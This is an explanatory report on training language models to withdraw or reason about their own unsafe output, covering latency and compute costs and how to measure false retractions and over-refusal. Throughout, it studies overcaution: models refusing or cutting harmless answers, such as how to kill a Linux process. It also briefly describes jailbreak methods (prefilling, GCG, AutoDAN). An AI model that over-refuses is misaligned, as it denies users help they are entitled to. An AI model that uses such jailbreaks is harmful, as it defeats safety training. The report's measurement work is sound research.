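# Helpfulness, latency and compute costs of training language models to correct their own unsafe output

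## How trained self-correction works and where its costs come from

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train such models to decline harmful requests, and much of the effect is on the opening words of a reply, where the model learns to refuse. If the opening is unsafe, this training does little to prevent the rest. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, observe that a model that has produced part of an unsafe answer tends to continue it.

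Developers train models to change course when their own text or reasoning becomes unsafe. The model may withdraw everything and begin the answer again (a full restart), withdraw only the unsafe part (a partial rewind), or write safety reasoning, weighing whether the request or draft is safe, before it continues. This training can also lead the model to withdraw or refuse harmless answers. Self-correction makes the user wait while the model generates text that nobody reads, and text already on the screen is awkward to take back.

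### One token at a time

Models work in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The server (the software that runs the model and sends text to the user) turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Some tokens stand for commands instead of words, such as the one that ends an answer, and the server draws them the same way. To withdraw text, the model gives a high score to a withdrawal token. An operator who wants fewer withdrawals can subtract a number from that score (a logit bias).

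A naive version of this loop would reprocess the whole text in every round. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide to running large models *How To Scale Your Model*, explains how servers avoid this. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a new token using two sets of numbers from earlier tokens, called keys and values. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. The server stores them in a key-value cache and processes only the newest token in each round.

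With the cache in place, a request passes through two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, fills the cache and produces the first token of the answer. The chip's arithmetic usually sets the speed here, because the model can handle hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens in parallel. The second phase, decode, produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. For each of those tokens the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the cache from memory, and the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model gives a lower bound for one decode step:

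step time ≥ (number of simultaneous requests × cache size per request + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

Requests that run together share each fetch of the weights, but each request needs its own cache. For LLaMA 2-13B, an older open model with 13 billion parameters, the cache takes about 0.8 megabytes per token of context, or 6.7 gigabytes for 8,192 tokens. The weights take 26 gigabytes. On eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, the lower bound on the time per step is about 5 milliseconds for one such request and about 12 milliseconds for eight together.

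The number of decode steps matters most to the user. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that a longer output means a longer wait, and that a model that writes out "thoughts" first delays the first token the user can see. A discarded token or a hidden reasoning token takes as much work to generate as one in the final answer.

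How noticeable the delay is also depends on where the extra tokens fall. In *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) distinguish the time to the first token, the time between tokens and the time to the last token, and they put typical reading speed at about 6 tokens per second. Many servers generate text faster than that, so users may not notice a short pause in the middle of an answer because they are still catching up, but a pause before the first word leaves them with nothing to read.

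### Full restart

Zhang and colleagues add a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model generates this token, the server discards everything generated before it and treats what follows as the answer. In one example, the model starts to answer a request for a violent manifesto with "Sure," then resets and asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way. In the simplest version, the server waits until generation has finished and shows the user only the text after the reset. The method assumes at most one reset per answer, but if the model resets several times, the server keeps the text after the last one.

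The discarded draft is hidden from the user but stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer second attempt. Its keys and values therefore stay in the cache, and every later step reads them. The restart needs no second prefill, because the model continues from where it is. If an operator instead deleted the draft and resubmitted the prompt, the server would process the prompt twice unless it had kept the prompt's keys and values for reuse, which *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes as prefix caching.

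### Partial rewind

Restarting suits a reply that was wrong from the beginning much better than a long, mostly good one, such as the example in *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) of pages of correct code with one offensive comment. The paper's model marks the bad passage with a backtrack token, copies it word for word, and then writes a replacement after a second special token. The copy shows which words to remove, but the model has to generate those words twice.

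*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) omits the copy. The model generates one token for the kind of violation and another for the number of preceding tokens to delete. Software between the model and the user deletes those tokens from the output, and the model continues from the point before the violation. The deleted tokens stay in the cache, as in the full restart. The user sees one continuous text as long as the server has a hold-back buffer, which holds a few tokens before showing them.

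### Safety reasoning

The check can also be written as ordinary text. *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to interrupt itself partway through an answer. After a first marker, the model writes what is wrong with the text so far ("My plan to perform a cyber attack is highly unethical and illegal"). After a second marker, it writes what it should do instead, then finishes the answer accordingly. The method is meant for requests that hide their purpose inside a puzzle, so the harm appears only partway through the reply. Ma and colleagues also describe an earlier method, STAIR, which puts the reasoning before the answer.

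The operator decides what the user sees. Safety reasoning is usually not meant for the user, and a server can remove the text between the markers. When the reasoning comes in the middle of an answer, removing it still leaves the suspect draft that came before it. Ma and colleagues' format joins draft, reflection and continuation into one sequence and has no command to delete the draft, so an operator who wants it deleted has to add that step.

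### A harmless request, followed through

Suppose a user asks how to kill a process on a Linux computer. The right answer explains how to find the process ID, end the process with `kill`, and force it to end with `kill -9` if it does not respond. The request is harmless, but the word "kill" can sound dangerous. In this example, the answer is 120 tokens long, the first token arrives after 0.2 seconds, and each further token takes 25 milliseconds. These numbers and the lengths of the corrections below are invented.

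When a model that corrects itself by restarting its whole response makes no correction, the request runs exactly as it would on an ordinary model. A false trigger is a correction that starts although the text so far was safe. If one occurs after 40 tokens, those tokens and the reset token are wasted, and the user waits about a second longer for the first token that will stay (the time to first lasting token). The second attempt may repeat the good answer or replace it with a refusal, since a reset so often comes before a refusal in training.

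A partial rewind does less damage. The model reaches the line about `kill -9`, flags 12 tokens of it as violent, generates its two command tokens and writes something milder. That wastes 14 tokens and causes a pause of about a third of a second, probably without the reader noticing. The older format, which includes the copy, would waste 26 tokens. The user may lose the part of the answer about the forced kill, with nothing on the screen to show that it was ever there, and a count of refusals would not include this loss.

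A model that reasons about safety before answering generates extra tokens even when all goes well. It might write 40 tokens concluding that "kill" is a technical term and the request is fine, which delays the answer by a second. If it reaches the wrong conclusion, the user waits just as long and gets a refusal. This is a reflective refusal, meaning an over-refusal (the refusal of a request that the model should have answered) that results from safety reasoning. A model that reasons in the middle of its answer adds tokens only when something triggers the reasoning. If the trigger is false, the 40 tokens interrupt the answer, and the model then either resumes or abandons it.

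| Case | Tokens generated | First lasting token | Last token | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, or a correction that stays idle | 120 | 0.2 s | 3.2 s | Full answer |
| Full restart, false trigger, answer rewritten | 161 | 1.2 s | 4.2 s | Full answer |
| Full restart, false trigger, 15-token refusal | 56 | 1.2 s | 1.6 s | Refusal |
| Partial rewind, false trigger | 134 | 0.2 s | 3.5 s | Answer, perhaps with a gap |
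| Reasoning first, correct verdict | 160 | 1.2 s | 4.2 s | Full answer |
| Reasoning first, wrong verdict, 15-token refusal | 55 | 1.2 s | 1.6 s | Refusal |
| Reasoning mid-answer, false trigger, answer resumed | 160 | 0.2 s | 4.2 s | Full answer, with a one-second pause |

Refusals use the fewest tokens and the least time of any responses in the table. A model that wrongly refuses many requests will therefore look efficient to anyone who measures only tokens and time.

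### Paying on trigger and paying every time

In the example, a false restart wastes 41 tokens, about as many as the 40 used by a round of prior reasoning, but the two differ in how often they occur. A retraction (any withdrawal of generated text) adds tokens and time only when something triggers it. If one harmless request in a hundred triggers a restart, the average waste is 0.41 tokens per harmless request. Safety reasoning on every request adds 40 tokens each time, even when the request is harmless.

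The ability to retract adds almost no computation when the model doesn't use it, because the model already scores every token in its vocabulary at each step, and the withdrawal token is just one more to score. Zhang and colleagues suggest viewing their method as a classifier that runs on top of generation and judges the text again after each token. That judgement needs no extra pass through the model, whereas safety reasoning writes out its judgement in tokens, each of which needs its own pass.

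An average hides the fact that the whole delay falls on the one user in a hundred whose answer restarts, and that the delay is longer when the restart comes later in the answer. Reasoning in the middle of an answer also affects only some users if the model writes it only when it detects a possible problem, but it adds overhead for everyone if the model has learned to reflect in every answer.

### How a model learns to correct itself

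Training has a different kind of drawback because it changes the model's weights, which can change any answer, including those without a correction. This is partly why developers mix ordinary question-and-answer data into each stage.

The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples. Zhang and colleagues take a harmful prompt with one safe and one unsafe response, and cut the unsafe response at random points until a safety classifier labels the opening as unsafe. They then train the model to continue that opening with the reset token and the safe response. They don't train it to imitate the unsafe opening itself, since that would make the opening more likely. For the partial rewind, Sel and colleagues' 2026 method inserts a harmful passage into a good answer, so they know exactly how far back the model should go and how the text should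 continue. Ma and colleagues have the model answer a disguised harmful request, cut the answer at a random point and have a stronger teacher model write the reflection.

Zhang and colleagues next use preference training, which takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the one marked as better relative to the other. In some pairs, the better response opens unsafely, then resets and gives a safe answer, while the other is the full unsafe answer. Other pairs discourage resets after a safe opening.

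In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge (often another language model) scores them, and the training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. In the 2026 method of Sel and colleagues, a safe answer without a rewind scores +1, as does a rewind that removes a real violation and leaves a safe, coherent and useful text. An uncorrected violation scores −1, and a needless rewind scores −0.5. The operator runs the full training once per model, which took Sel and colleagues about 800 GPU hours, including 550 for the reinforcement learning.

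The scoring rule largely determines which mistakes the model learns to avoid. Ma and colleagues give 1 point for a harmless final answer and 0 for a harmful one, plus a bonus if the model reflected and the result was harmless. The rule does not measure usefulness, so for the question about the Linux process, a needless reflection followed by a refusal would score higher than a plain correct answer. How much this matters in practice depends on how many harmless requests the training includes and on what the rest of the training rewards.

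## How to measure the costs

Each cost is the difference that self-correction training makes, such as how much longer users wait or how many more harmless requests the model refuses. To measure it, an evaluator needs an otherwise identical model without that training, and prompts on which the two models could differ.

### The procedure

The second model, the baseline, starts from the same pretrained model and trains on the same data in the same proportions, but without the examples of self-correction. Zhang and colleagues built such a baseline for their full-restart method, starting from pretrained models without safety training because the instruction-tuned versions had already gone through heavy safety tuning on private data. The proportions also matter. About a tenth of their training data concerned safety, and when they tried half, the model became much less helpful without becoming meaningfully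 safer. If the baseline had used a different mix, part of the gap in helpfulness would have come from the mix rather than from restarts. A comparison with the developer's original model is also useful, but it measures the cost of all the safety training together.

The evaluator then needs three sets of prompts, kept separate: ordinary requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and harmful requests. The ordinary requests should come from the operator's own traffic if possible. They are not enough by themselves, because random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *OR-Bench*). The harmful set shows how often the model corrects itself when it should. Trigger rates can differ a hundredfold between the sets, so a pooled average would mostly reflect how many prompts of each kind the evaluator included.

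Both models need the same settings, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the temperature. In *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a Llama 2 chat model flatly refused 38% of 250 harmless questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Temperature controls how often the server picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. At temperature 0, a reset occurs only where the reset token has the highest score. At higher temperatures, a reset has a small chance of occurring at every position. If that chance were 1 in 100,000 per token, about 0.3% of 300-token answers would contain a reset, and a test at temperature 0 might find none. The evaluator should therefore use the temperature that users will get.

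For each response, the log must record the position of every trigger, all discarded text and any safety reasoning, even though the user never sees them. It should also record the final answer and the time of each token. If the log held only final answers, a reader couldn't tell which ones the model had restarted.

A judge (a person or another model) then reads the draft that came before each trigger, without seeing what came after, and decides whether it was already unsafe. If it was safe, the trigger was false. The judge has to label only the draft, even if the request was harmful. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a tutorial on spreading fake news, and the model declines, resets and declines again. The request was harmful, but the first refusal was safe, so the trigger was false. Drafts often stop in mid-sentence, which makes them harder to classify than finished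 answers, so a sample of the labels is worth checking by hand.

The last step is to record whether the user got an answer. This includes responses without a trigger, since the training can change those too. For partial rewinds, comparing the response with the baseline's answer can show whether useful content was lost.

### The measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Trigger rate | responses with at least one trigger ÷ all responses |
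| False-trigger rate | responses with at least one false trigger ÷ all responses |
| Over-refusal rate | harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests |
| Extra tokens per request | (discarded tokens + command tokens + safety-reasoning tokens) ÷ requests |
| Time to first lasting token | arrival of the first token that stays in the user's answer − arrival of the request |
| Effective throughput | tokens in final answers ÷ seconds spent on the whole run |
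| Slow-tail delay | the delay that 5% of requests exceed (95th percentile) and the delay that 1% exceed (99th percentile) |

The evaluator calculates each measure separately for each prompt set and for both models. The cost is the difference between the models.

Some papers divide false triggers by all triggers instead of all responses, and the two results can be very different. If 10 responses in 10,000 contain a trigger and 9 of those triggers are false, the false-trigger rate is 0.09%, but 90% of the triggers are false. The false-trigger rate measures how often users are affected, while the share of triggers that are false is more useful to a developer who wants to know how well the model recognises unsafe text.

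*ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as an over-refusal if the request is harmless, the model refuses it, and the reason for the refusal is safety. The third condition excludes cases where the model declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer.

When a full restart discards *d* tokens, including the reset token, and each token takes *s* seconds, the time to first lasting token grows by *d* × *s*. Hidden reasoning before the answer also increases this time. A partial rewind partway through an answer does not, so the evaluator should also record the longest pause between lasting tokens. In the Linux process example, the restarted full answer delivered 120 tokens in 4.2 seconds, an effective throughput of about 29 tokens per second, compared with about 38 for the ordinary answer. Over many requests, it is best to total the tokens and the seconds before dividing,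 because averaging the separate ratios gives a 15-token refusal as much weight as a long answer.

### Weighting by traffic

Test sets contain far more dangerous-looking and harmful prompts than real traffic does. To estimate the cost in use, the evaluator weights each type of request by its share of the traffic:

expected extra tokens per request = sum over request types of: traffic share × (trigger rate × discarded tokens per trigger + always-on reasoning tokens)

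If the model writes safety reasoning only after a trigger, the length of that reasoning joins the discarded tokens in the formula.

Suppose 98% of requests are ordinary, 1.5% look dangerous but are harmless, and 0.5% are harmful. The model restarts on 0.1% of the ordinary requests, 5% of the harmless ones that look dangerous, and 50% of the harmful ones. Each restart discards 40 tokens, including the reset token. These numbers are invented.

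| Request type | Traffic share | Trigger rate | Retractions per million requests | Discarded tokens per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.1% | 980 | 39,200 |
| Dangerous-looking but harmless | 1.5% | 5% | 750 | 30,000 |
| Harmful | 0.5% | 50% | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| All | 100% | 0.42% | 4,230 | 169,200 |

The average is about 0.17 extra tokens per request, which no operator would notice on a bill. Yet 1,730 of the 4,230 retractions, about 41%, fall on harmless requests, even though the model restarts on harmful requests 500 times as often as on ordinary ones. There are simply so many ordinary requests. (The 41% is not quite the share of false triggers, because a model can write something unsafe in reply to a harmless request, and it can reset a perfectly safe draft in reply to a harmful one.)

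Now suppose a different model writes 70 tokens of safety reasoning before every 300-token answer. This adds about 23% to the tokens of every request, or about 400 times as many tokens as the restarts add. At 25 milliseconds per token, every user waits 1.75 seconds longer, whereas restarts delay about 4 users in 1,000 by a second each.

The result depends heavily on the trigger rate for ordinary requests. If that rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the average would still be only about half a token per request, but 81% of retractions would occur on harmless requests.

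Any score that combines results on harmful and harmless prompts also depends on the proportion of each. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. One of the paper's models refuses 94.6% of 313 harmful prompts and 11.4% of 500 ordinary ones, for an F1 of 89%. If only 0.5% of requests were harmful, as in the invented traffic above, and the two refusal rates stayed the same, about 4% of the refusals would be justified and the F1 would fall to about 8%. The two refusal rates are much easier to apply to other settings than a combined score.

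### How many prompts are enough

A small test can easily miss a rare trigger. If a model triggers on a share *p* of harmless requests, the chance of seeing no trigger in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, every *p* for which this chance is below 5%. That leaves an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ *n*:

| Harmless prompts without a trigger | Highest trigger rate still possible (95% confidence) |
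|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Finding no triggers in 300 prompts only rules out rates above about 1%. In the traffic example, the true rate for ordinary requests is 0.1%. A test with 300 ordinary prompts would find no trigger about 74% of the time, and the evaluator might conclude that restarts never happen to ordinary users.

When triggers or refusals occur, the margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts is about 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). If a model refuses 5% of 250 prompts, its true refusal rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Giving both models the same prompts helps, because the evaluator can then look at the prompts on which they differ. Suppose that out of 500 harmless prompts, 20 are refused only by the self-correcting model and 8 only by the baseline. The increase is 12 in 500, or 2.4 percentage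 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 4.5 points. This is decent evidence that self-correction increases refusals, but the size of the increase is still very uncertain.

All this assumes that the prompts are independent. Cui and colleagues produced OR-Bench by rewriting each harmful request into five milder ones, so a model that refuses one of the five will probably refuse some of the others. Repeated answers to one prompt aren't independent either. They show how stable the model's behaviour is on that prompt, but 50 prompts with five answers each give less information than 250 different prompts.

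### Test sets for over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand, with 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some use figures of speech, and others mention a historical event, violence in a video game or a fictional character's private details. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts with as few changes as possible, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". These help identify models that score well on the safe questions only because they answer everything.

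XSTest is useful for finding models that react to single words. Röttger and colleagues note that all its prompts are short, simple English questions without an earlier conversation, that some are contrived, and that a good score doesn't show that a model is well calibrated in general. The set has also become easy. Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, answers nearly all of the questions properly, according to Cui and colleagues. XSTest can also miss false corrections by models trained to correct themselves, because a short question with a short answer gives the model little text in which to start one.

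OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories such as violence, privacy and self-harm. Cui and colleagues used a language model with few safety restrictions to write harmful requests and rewrite them so that they still sound harmful but are safe to answer. They kept a rewritten prompt if at least two of three other models classified it as safe. A separate set has 600 toxic prompts. Many papers use the "hard" subset of about 1,000 prompts, each of which at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. This selection makes refusal rates high and puts the models used for it at a disadvantage. Cui and colleagues recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset and 73% of the full set.

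The hard prompts may not all be harmless. For *ORFuzz*, 20 volunteers read a random tenth of the hard subset and judged about half of the prompts to be harmful, including a request for ways to express controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection". This can be consistent with Cui and colleagues' estimate that only about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their vote are toxic. That percentage of 80,000 is 1,440 prompts, more than the entire hard subset, and a rule that keeps whatever several models refuse will tend to select the toxic prompts. Some of the gap also comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful, since the volunteers agreed with each other only moderately. The hard subset is therefore a poor basis for an absolute over-refusal rate unless someone has checked the prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts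 and 214 from XSTest, and fixes the version of each dataset so that others can repeat the test.

Newer sets try to be harder, broader or more realistic:

- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, provide about 1,100 test prompts in 44 categories. One model tries to write prompts that sound harmful, another checks them, and the prompts that remain have each drawn a refusal from at least one model. People then checked the test set. There are also 15,000 training examples, so a good score means less if the developer trained on them.
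- The ORFuzz set has 1,855 prompts, which an automated search found by changing prompts until models refused them. Ten models refused 64% of them on average. That makes the set good at exposing differences and unsuitable as an estimate of how often users meet a refusal.
- *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the XSTest design to 580 single prompts, 340 of them safe, and adds a second set with conversations of several turns. The conversations matter for self-correction because a model may react to something harmless that it wrote earlier.
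- OverBench, from *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025), collects 450,000 prompts generated to provoke particular models. An evaluator who generates new ones should do so against the baseline as well as the self-correcting model, or the comparison will favour whichever model the search ignored.
- Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 141 biology prompts in 47 groups of three. Within a group, the task stays the same while the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism or a toxin. A lab that wants to use a model for protein design would learn more from these than from questions about killing time at an airport.

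The choice of test set can change the result, so an evaluator should report results on at least two sets separately. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that over-refusal depends heavily on the benchmark, the judge, the mix of prompts and the setting in which people use the model.

### Judging refusals

The simplest way to find refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues compared this method with their own hand labels. They labelled 8.4% of GPT-4's answers as full or partial refusals, while the search flagged 13.2%. One answer it wrongly flagged began by saying sorry about the user's dead hamster. For Llama 2 with its system prompt, the search flagged only 48.4%, compared with 59.6% by hand. When GPT-4 was used to judge the answers instead, it missed most of the partial refusals. Both automatic methods still ranked the models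 in the same order as the hand labels did, so they are safer for comparing models than for estimating how often a model refuses. When a model corrects itself, the search must cover only the final answer, since a discarded draft or safety reasoning may contain the same phrases.

A yes-or-no label can't record responses that fall between a full answer and a refusal. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest biology prompts. Papers also treat such middle cases differently. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* counts indirect refusals as refusals. *FalseReject* has a class for answers that help while avoiding the risky part, and counts them as successes in one of its two scores. DeepSeek-R1 complies fully with 87.5% of the FalseReject test prompts, but its score rises to 99.7% when partial answers count. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with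 Competing Rewards* (2026) has a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a reply that refuses even safe neighbouring requests. An evaluation of self-correction needs at least three labels (full answer, partial answer and refusal), because a partial rewind can turn a full answer into a partial one.

Model judges sometimes decline to give a verdict. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none of them. The missing verdicts tend to concern sensitive texts, so leaving them out distorts the over-refusal rate. A simple remedy is to calculate the rate twice, first counting every missing verdict as a refusal and then counting none. It also helps to use several judges from companies whose models are not in the test, as Weidener and colleagues did. They settled three-way disagreements by choosing the strictest label, which can only raise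 refusal rates, and evaluators who do the same should disclose it.

### Why mathematics and knowledge scores are not enough

Scores in mathematics, science and coding help show whether safety training has damaged a model's skills, but they can miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests. Papers on safety training often report unchanged scores in these subjects as evidence that the model is as helpful as before. But an equation contains nothing that sounds dangerous, so a model that has started refusing harmless requests containing the word "kill" can still solve it as well as before.

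In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), for example, models with either of two defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and coding questions on average, but their refusal rates on XSTest were 8 and 16 percentage points higher than the undefended model's. Refusals of ordinary requests can also rise while test scores hold steady. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, safety training left one 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics and science scores roughly unchanged but raised its refusals of ordinary requests from 4.0% to 11.4%.

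### Reporting delay

A count of extra tokens doesn't depend on the computer, but the delay they cause depends on the hardware and how busy it is. By the lower bounds given earlier for LLaMA 2-13B, the same 40 discarded tokens would take at least 0.2 seconds on a quiet server and nearly 0.5 seconds on one running eight requests at once. A larger model, a slower chip or longer prompts would also change the delay.

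Anyone who reports a delay should name the model, the type and number of chips, the serving software and its version, the number of requests processed at once (the batch size), and the lengths of the prompts and answers. Zhang and colleagues, who measured an average delay of about one second on harmful prompts, state that they used the vLLM serving software on a single H100 GPU. They don't give the batch size, which makes it hard to predict the delay on a busy server.

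The evaluator should measure latency until text reaches the user, with the same display settings that real users will have. If the server holds back the answer until generation has finished, the first lasting token may be generated after one second but reach the user after four.

Even percentiles can miss a delay that affects few requests. In the traffic example, only 0.42% of requests contain a retraction, so the 99th percentile over all requests may barely change even though more than 4,000 users in a million wait an extra second. An evaluation needs to report the 95th and 99th percentiles both for all requests and for triggered requests alone. This takes many triggered requests, because with only 100, the 99th percentile depends on the one or two slowest. At a trigger rate of 0.1%, collecting even those 100 takes about 100,000 ordinary requests. An operator can gather that many from live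 traffic much more easily than a researcher can from a test set.

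## Unnecessary retractions on harmless requests

Zhang and colleagues trained two models that restart on about half of harmful requests. The models' restart rate on harmless requests is much harder to establish, because Zhang and colleagues report restart rates only for harmful ones.

The harmful set had 1,033 prompts from four public collections, and both models answered at temperature 0. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B restarted in 2.4% of its answers and Llama-3-8B in 0.2%. Preference training raised these rates to 60.6% and 49.9%. With supervised fine-tuning alone, learning to restart lowered Llama's share of unsafe answers only from 5.3% to 4.8%, while preference training lowered it to 1.5%. A developer who skipped preference training to avoid needless restarts would therefore lose most of the safety benefit.

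Zhang and colleagues write that their models "virtually never" restarted in tests unrelated to safety, but they don't give a number. Their main test of this kind was MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing and mathematics. Even if no question led to a restart, the true rate could be almost 4%. In an appendix, they also ran the Llama model on prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They plot the restart rate but don't state it in the text. They report virtually no effect on throughput and a small effect on waiting time, which they say a logit bias against the reset token can reduce. Since the bias shortens the wait by preventing restarts, some of these answers presumably restarted.

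OpenAssistant is also an easy test for these models, because about 90% of their training data came from the same collection. Neither test focuses on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as the question about killing a Linux process. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report the same restart rates and add no test of over-refusal.

### How many restarts are false triggers

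Zhang and colleagues conclude from the high restart rates that some restarts follow safe text. One way to test this is to compare restarts with the unsafe answers of the baseline, the model that had the same training data without restarts. On the 1,033 harmful prompts, the Llama baseline gave about 54 unsafe answers (5.2%), while the restarting model restarted about 515 times. If its drafts were unsafe as often as the baseline's answers, at most about one restart in ten was necessary. For Gemma, the same calculation gives fewer than one in five. (In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues put the Llama baseline at 6.1% instead of the 5.2% in their results, which would make it about one in eight.)

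The weak point is the assumption about the drafts, since a model that can withdraw its text might write unsafe openings more often than the baseline. But when Zhang and colleagues suppressed the reset token with a strong logit bias, the restarting model's rate of unsafe answers only doubled, to about 3%. Most of the drafts would therefore have become safe answers anyway, unless the model still restarted often despite the bias.

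The estimate also applies only at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the Llama baseline's share of unsafe answers rises to 14.4%, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the restarting model restarts at that temperature.

The jailbreak tests, by contrast, use attacks meant to draw out harmful answers. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply ("Sure, I'm happy to help with that"). GCG adds a string of near-gibberish to the request, which a program has optimised for this purpose. AutoDAN wraps the request in a long role-playing prompt.

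| Harmful requests | Model | Unsafe answers, baseline | Restarts | Restarts per unsafe baseline answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Gemma | 10.8% | 60.6% | 5.6 |
| No attack | Llama | 5.2% | 49.9% | 9.6 |
| Prefilling | Gemma | 50.4% | 92.7% | 1.8 |
| Prefilling | Llama | 85.0% | 98.9% | 1.2 |
| GCG | Gemma | 77.0% | 53.0% | 0.7 |
| GCG | Llama | 62.5% | 69.0% | 1.1 |
| AutoDAN | Gemma | 82.0% | 23.5% | 0.3 |
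| AutoDAN | Llama | 84.0% | 84.5% | 1.0 |

Under attack, restarts are roughly as common as the unsafe answers they should prevent, or too rare to prevent them all. On plain harmful requests, restarts far outnumber unsafe answers. The baseline already handles about nine in ten of these requests safely, so many of the restarts probably interrupt a refusal.

The appendix contains two examples of the model restarting from safe text. Zhang and colleagues present one of them, a reply to a request for a fake-news tutorial, as a correct restart from an unsafe draft, although the draft was already a refusal. They do describe the other as a restart from safe text. In it, the model refuses to help with identity theft, restarts and refuses again. A third example has the opposite fault, because the model writes a film director's threats to an actor and never restarts.

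A refusal is already safe, so when a model resets after one, the draft's wording is very unlikely to be the cause. The model may have learned to reset whenever the topic of the request is dangerous, regardless of what it has written. If so, unnecessary resets would be most likely on harmless requests that look dangerous, and tests on ordinary conversation would not reveal them.

Labelling the discarded drafts would help to settle this. Zhang and colleagues did not do so systematically in either version of the paper, although they used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label the final answers. Very short drafts would still need a labelling rule. In the violent manifesto example, the model writes only "Sure," before it resets. The word is harmless by itself, but it also begins a harmful answer. If half of the drafts were like this, the share of false triggers would depend mostly on the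 labelling rule.

### Restarts that end in an answer and restarts that end in a refusal

A restart from one refusal to another wastes time but takes no help away from the user. On a harmless request, a false trigger can do either kind of damage, and the increase in over-refusal is roughly:

false-trigger rate × share of false triggers that end in a refusal

As an invented example, suppose two models each falsely restart on 50 of 1,000 harmless requests that look dangerous, and would otherwise have answered those 50. If 40 of the first model's restarts end in a refusal, its over-refusal rate rises by 4 percentage points. If only 5 of the second model's do, its rate rises by half a point, and the other 45 users get their answers late. An evaluator would need to count refusals to tell the models apart, and restarts to notice the late answers.

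A model that resets by mistake during a harmless request may then refuse it, because in Zhang and colleagues' training data the text after a reset is always the safe response to a harmful request. They describe no examples in which the model resets during a harmless request and then gives a full answer. But the discarded draft stays in the model's context, so a model that had begun a good answer could resume it. Their published results don't show what the model writes after mistaken resets on harmless requests.

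### Discouraging restarts in preference training

Zhang and colleagues train their models against needless restarts, using preference pairs in which the worse response contains one. In their example, a user asks where to hide cocaine at work. The better response is a plain refusal, while the worse one begins with the same refusal, resets after "I cannot help" and then suggests a water bottle.

Since both responses begin with the same words, that part cancels out when the training compares their probabilities, and the training increases what is left:

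change in log p(rest of the refusal) − change in log p(reset token) − change in log p(unsafe answer after the reset)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and each change is relative to the model before preference training. The reset is a single token, while the unsafe answer may have a hundred. The model can therefore learn the preference mostly by making the unsafe answer less likely, with little change to the probability of the reset. The pair trains the model to avoid unsafe text after a reset, rather than to avoid resetting when the text is safe.

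Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative that would separate these lessons. The better response is again a refusal without a reset, but the worse one resets and then gives a different safe response. Everything in the worse response is safe, so its main fault is the needless reset. Other training pairs already make safe text after a reset more likely, so the easiest way for a model to satisfy all the pairs is probably to reset less often from safe text. Resetting from safe text is exactly the mistake in the examples about fake news and identity theft. They did not try this alternative because they wanted to keep the method simple.

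They also do not describe a pair in which the request is harmless, the better response is a full answer, and the worse response resets into a refusal. Harmless requests enter their training only through ordinary OpenAssistant pairs, in which the better response is the higher-ranked of two human answers. Those pairs give the model practice at answering without a reset, but none of them directly penalises a reset.

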